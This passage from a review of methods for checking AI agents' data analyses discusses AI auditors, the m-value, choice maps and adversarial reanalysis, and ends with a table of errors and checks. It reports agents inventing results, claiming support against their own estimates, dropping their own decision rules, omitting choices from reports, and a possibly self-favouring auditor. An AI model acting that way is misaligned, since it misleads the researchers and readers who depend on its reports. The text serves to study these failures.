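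Asking models to vote works less well than pooling their findings. A pooled review needs only one model to notice an error, while a vote needs most of them to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

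where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 gives about two votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.3.

### When reviewers approve opposite conclusions

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, as well as the finished report. The auditor scored each analysis on 13 points, such as whether it estimated the right quantity. The researchers added this step after agents in some early runs invented results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

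The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs. It rejected 23% of runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of runs with the most extreme instruction to find support. This removed much of the worst work, but the remaining runs still disagreed with each other, and the prompt still influenced their results. The auditor also did not consistently catch cases where an agent reported support for a hypothesis although the estimate pointed the other way. These cases made up fewer than 1% of runs, and the researchers corrected them with a simple comparison of signs.

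Nobody measured how often the auditor's decisions were right. It rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the auditor, compared with 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet's runs may have been better, or the auditor may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own.

Human experts were only a little stricter than an AI reviewer in a study by Miao and colleagues. The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, checked 160 analyses by agents with opposing personas for errors serious enough that readers should not trust the estimate. It passed 137 of them (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed each of 40 randomly chosen analyses, and a majority found no major error in 31 of the 40 (78%).

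The experts often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The AI reviewer matched the expert majority on 70% of the analyses. Two reviewers who independently passed 86% and 78% of analyses would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22), so there is little evidence here that the AI and the experts objected to the same analyses.

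These pass rates come from a fairly generous review. The agents had already revised their analyses after criticism from another model, and the reviewers saw a structured summary with about as much detail as a published paper. They might have objected more often if they had seen the code and logs.

The main problem, however, was selection, which a reviewer could detect only by knowing what else the agent had tried. More careful reading would not have solved it. The pass rates were about the same for both personas, so the opposing conclusions did not come from one side doing worse work.

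### Limiting selection before and after the run

The easiest precaution is to word the prompt neutrally. The experiments with prompts and personas suggest that "estimate the effect of postal voting on turnout" is safer than "show that postal voting raises turnout" or a request for a "compelling" result. But even with a neutral prompt, the agent can choose its own specification.

Fixing the analysis before anyone sees the results removes more of this freedom. The plan should state the outcome, the sample, the statistical model and what result will count as support, such as a 95% confidence interval from the main specification that lies entirely above zero. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna's finished analyses on new data, false positives fell to about the usual 5%.

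The agent should not apply the rule itself, because Claude Code often dropped or replaced its own rules when it wrote its conclusions. A few lines of code can check whether the estimate meets the rule. A very simple check of this kind, which compared signs, corrected Bertran and colleagues' mislabelled runs.

Bertran and colleagues also argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. In their most extreme condition, the prompt told the agent not to mention the nature of the exercise in its report, so a reader could have learned this only from the prompt. Nobody has tested whether readers who see the prompts judge the results better. A researcher could also publish only the last of 30 prompts, which is a reason to keep the whole session log.

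Running an agent many times independently shows how much the answer depends on the agent's choices. A run in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so cost is seldom an obstacle. But the researcher has to fix the number of runs in advance and report them all, because running an agent 50 times and publishing only the favourite result is a faster form of p-hacking. Some of the runs should also use a different company's model, to reduce the mistakes the runs share.

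### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. The m-value, short for multiverse value, is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. In its two-sided form,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

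Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the postal-voting data, and a published report puts the effect on turnout at 3 points with a p-value of 0.01. Only four of the 200 analyses give 3 points or more, so the upper share is 4/200 = 0.02 and m = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The published effect is statistically significant but unusually large compared with the alternative analyses. If the report had given 1 point, and 90 of the 200 analyses gave 1 point or more, m would be 2 × 0.45 = 0.90, and the result would be typical.

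The p-value is based on how the result would vary if the same analysis were run on new samples of data, while the m-value is based on how it would vary with other analyses of the same data.

Miao and colleagues estimate m-values with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral personas analyse the data and log every specification they try, and an AI reviewer removes those with major errors. For the immigration question, the procedure cost about $100 and left 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same data could show a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

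They then compared 897 results from the human teams with this distribution. If the human results had been random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among the statistically significant results. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with Codex, 93% of the results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also arise because people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that none of the agents' analyses used. The number 4,392 also overstates the amount of information, because each agent chose its specifications after seeing the results of earlier ones, while the mathematical guarantee for the estimate assumes independent analyses.

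The m-value measures whether a result is typical, not whether it is true. If 190 of the 200 postal-voting analyses used the outdated legal definition, their wrong estimates would look typical, and an analyst who had read the law could get a very small m-value for the better answer. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the analysis differs from the others. The evidence for the method so far comes from one dataset, and no one has tested whether it identifies results that later fail to replicate.

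### Maps of an agent's choices

Two tools from 2026 try to show readers the alternative analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) displays several possible analyses side by side, with the choices that led to each result. The researchers tested the idea on 48 people with some statistical training. On one question, each participant saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen from one extreme of a set of nine. On another, each participant saw either three analyses or all nine.

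Participants who saw several analyses were less swayed by the extreme result. On a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely, they gave it 0.28 less weight. They also spent more than two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. The display showed them specific alternatives, which participants rarely thought of on their own. Showing nine analyses added little to showing three.

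The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a typical single analysis is less extreme than the ones in this test. The test also measured how close people's beliefs came to the middle of the nine results, which may not be the right answer. The three analyses were the ones with the lowest, middle and highest results, so someone had to run all nine before choosing them.

ForkSCOPE takes a collection of finished runs and uses a language model to extract each analytical decision from the code and the report. It groups equivalent decisions and links each one to the lines of code behind it. It also flags what Balaji and colleagues call silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report. For example, an agent might treat missing incomes as zero without reporting it.

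Most earlier studies sorted decisions into categories fixed by the researchers. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit its categories. The tool ForkSCOPE builds the categories from the code instead. It also hides how each choice affects the outcome, so that reviewers judge whether the choice is reasonable without knowing which answer it favours. Balaji and colleagues demonstrate the tool on the football-referee analyses but do not test whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

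### Asking an agent to break the result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to focus on refuting claims. Under their proposal, a result from existing data would be incomplete until it came with the best attempt to disprove it. Journals would require code that others can run, and reviewers would use an agent to look for a reasonable change to the analysis that makes the finding disappear. Agents have made such attempts easy, so researchers have less excuse for skipping them. Fa and Culjak also want new experiments where possible, because reanalysing the same data cannot rule out every alternative explanation.

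In one example, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One had to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first estimated that the depression score fell by 0.0045 points for each additional unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second estimated that it rose by 0.0005 points (p = 0.855).

These results conflict less than the verdicts suggest. The second agent's 95% confidence interval (−0.0050 to 0.0060) includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to refute the first. A careless reviewer could mistake it for a refutation.

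Nobody has tested the proposed standard as a whole. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an earlier system that designs a series of attempts to disprove a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. POPPER performed about as well as experts in bioinformatics, but it works only with existing databases. Other evidence suggests that false alarms will be a problem. Balani and Panda's brutally critical prompt led a model to doubt a real effect, and in Liu and colleagues' study, experts were unconvinced by nearly all the challenges they reviewed. An agent's objection is more useful when the agent names a specific alternative analysis, runs it and reports the new estimate with its uncertainty, so that a person can judge whether the alternative is better.

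### Errors and checks side by side

"Untested" in the table marks a check that has a good argument behind it but no measurement of how many errors it catches.

| Error | Check | Evidence that it works | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or dead web address | Automatic test, then correction by the model | Dead addresses fell from 5–16% to under 1% (Rao and colleagues) | Real pages that do not support the sentence; pages that block automated visitors |
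| Unsupported citation | Comparing each claim with its source | Large gain in astrophysics, none in machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*) | Relevant studies that the agent never cited |
| Missing study or disclosure | Separate search and a checklist of required items | Untested; AI reviewers all missed seven deletions (Litvak) | Anything absent from both the search and the checklist |
| Invented or stored result | Rerunning the code from raw data | Untested as a way to catch agents' errors | Coding errors that give the same wrong number every time |
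| Text that misdescribes the code | Reading the code and logs | Auditor's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% (Luo and colleagues) | About a quarter of the auditor's judgements were still wrong |
| Missing data or wrong definition | Independent rebuilding by a person | One detailed case, the postal-voting audit; rebuilding only a sample is untested | Rare errors outside the sample; mistakes that both sides make |
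| Biased text labels | Correction with a random human-coded sample | Removes the bias on average | Mistakes by the human coders; small effects lost in wider margins |
| Invalid statistical method | AI auditor or expert review | The auditor rejected a third of runs (Bertran and colleagues), but nobody measured its accuracy | Selective choice among defensible analyses |
| Result bent by the prompt | Neutral wording | Experiments show that wording changes results | Preferences the model has without any prompting |
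| Hidden instructions to the agent | Disclosed prompts | Untested | Earlier prompts that the researcher leaves out |
| Specification chosen for its result | Analysis and decision rule fixed in advance | False positives stayed near 5% when the analysis was fixed before the data | A poor plan; a rule that nobody enforces |
| Unusual result presented as typical | Many runs and the m-value | One dataset, with similar results from two agents (Miao and colleagues) | Errors that most of the runs share |
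| Reader unaware of alternatives | Map of the agent's choices | Readers relied less on an extreme result (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); ForkSCOPE is untested with reviewers | Alternatives that no run tried |
| Fragile finding | Adversarial reanalysis | Untested as a general standard (Fa and Culjak) | Flaws in the data themselves; false alarms against sound results |
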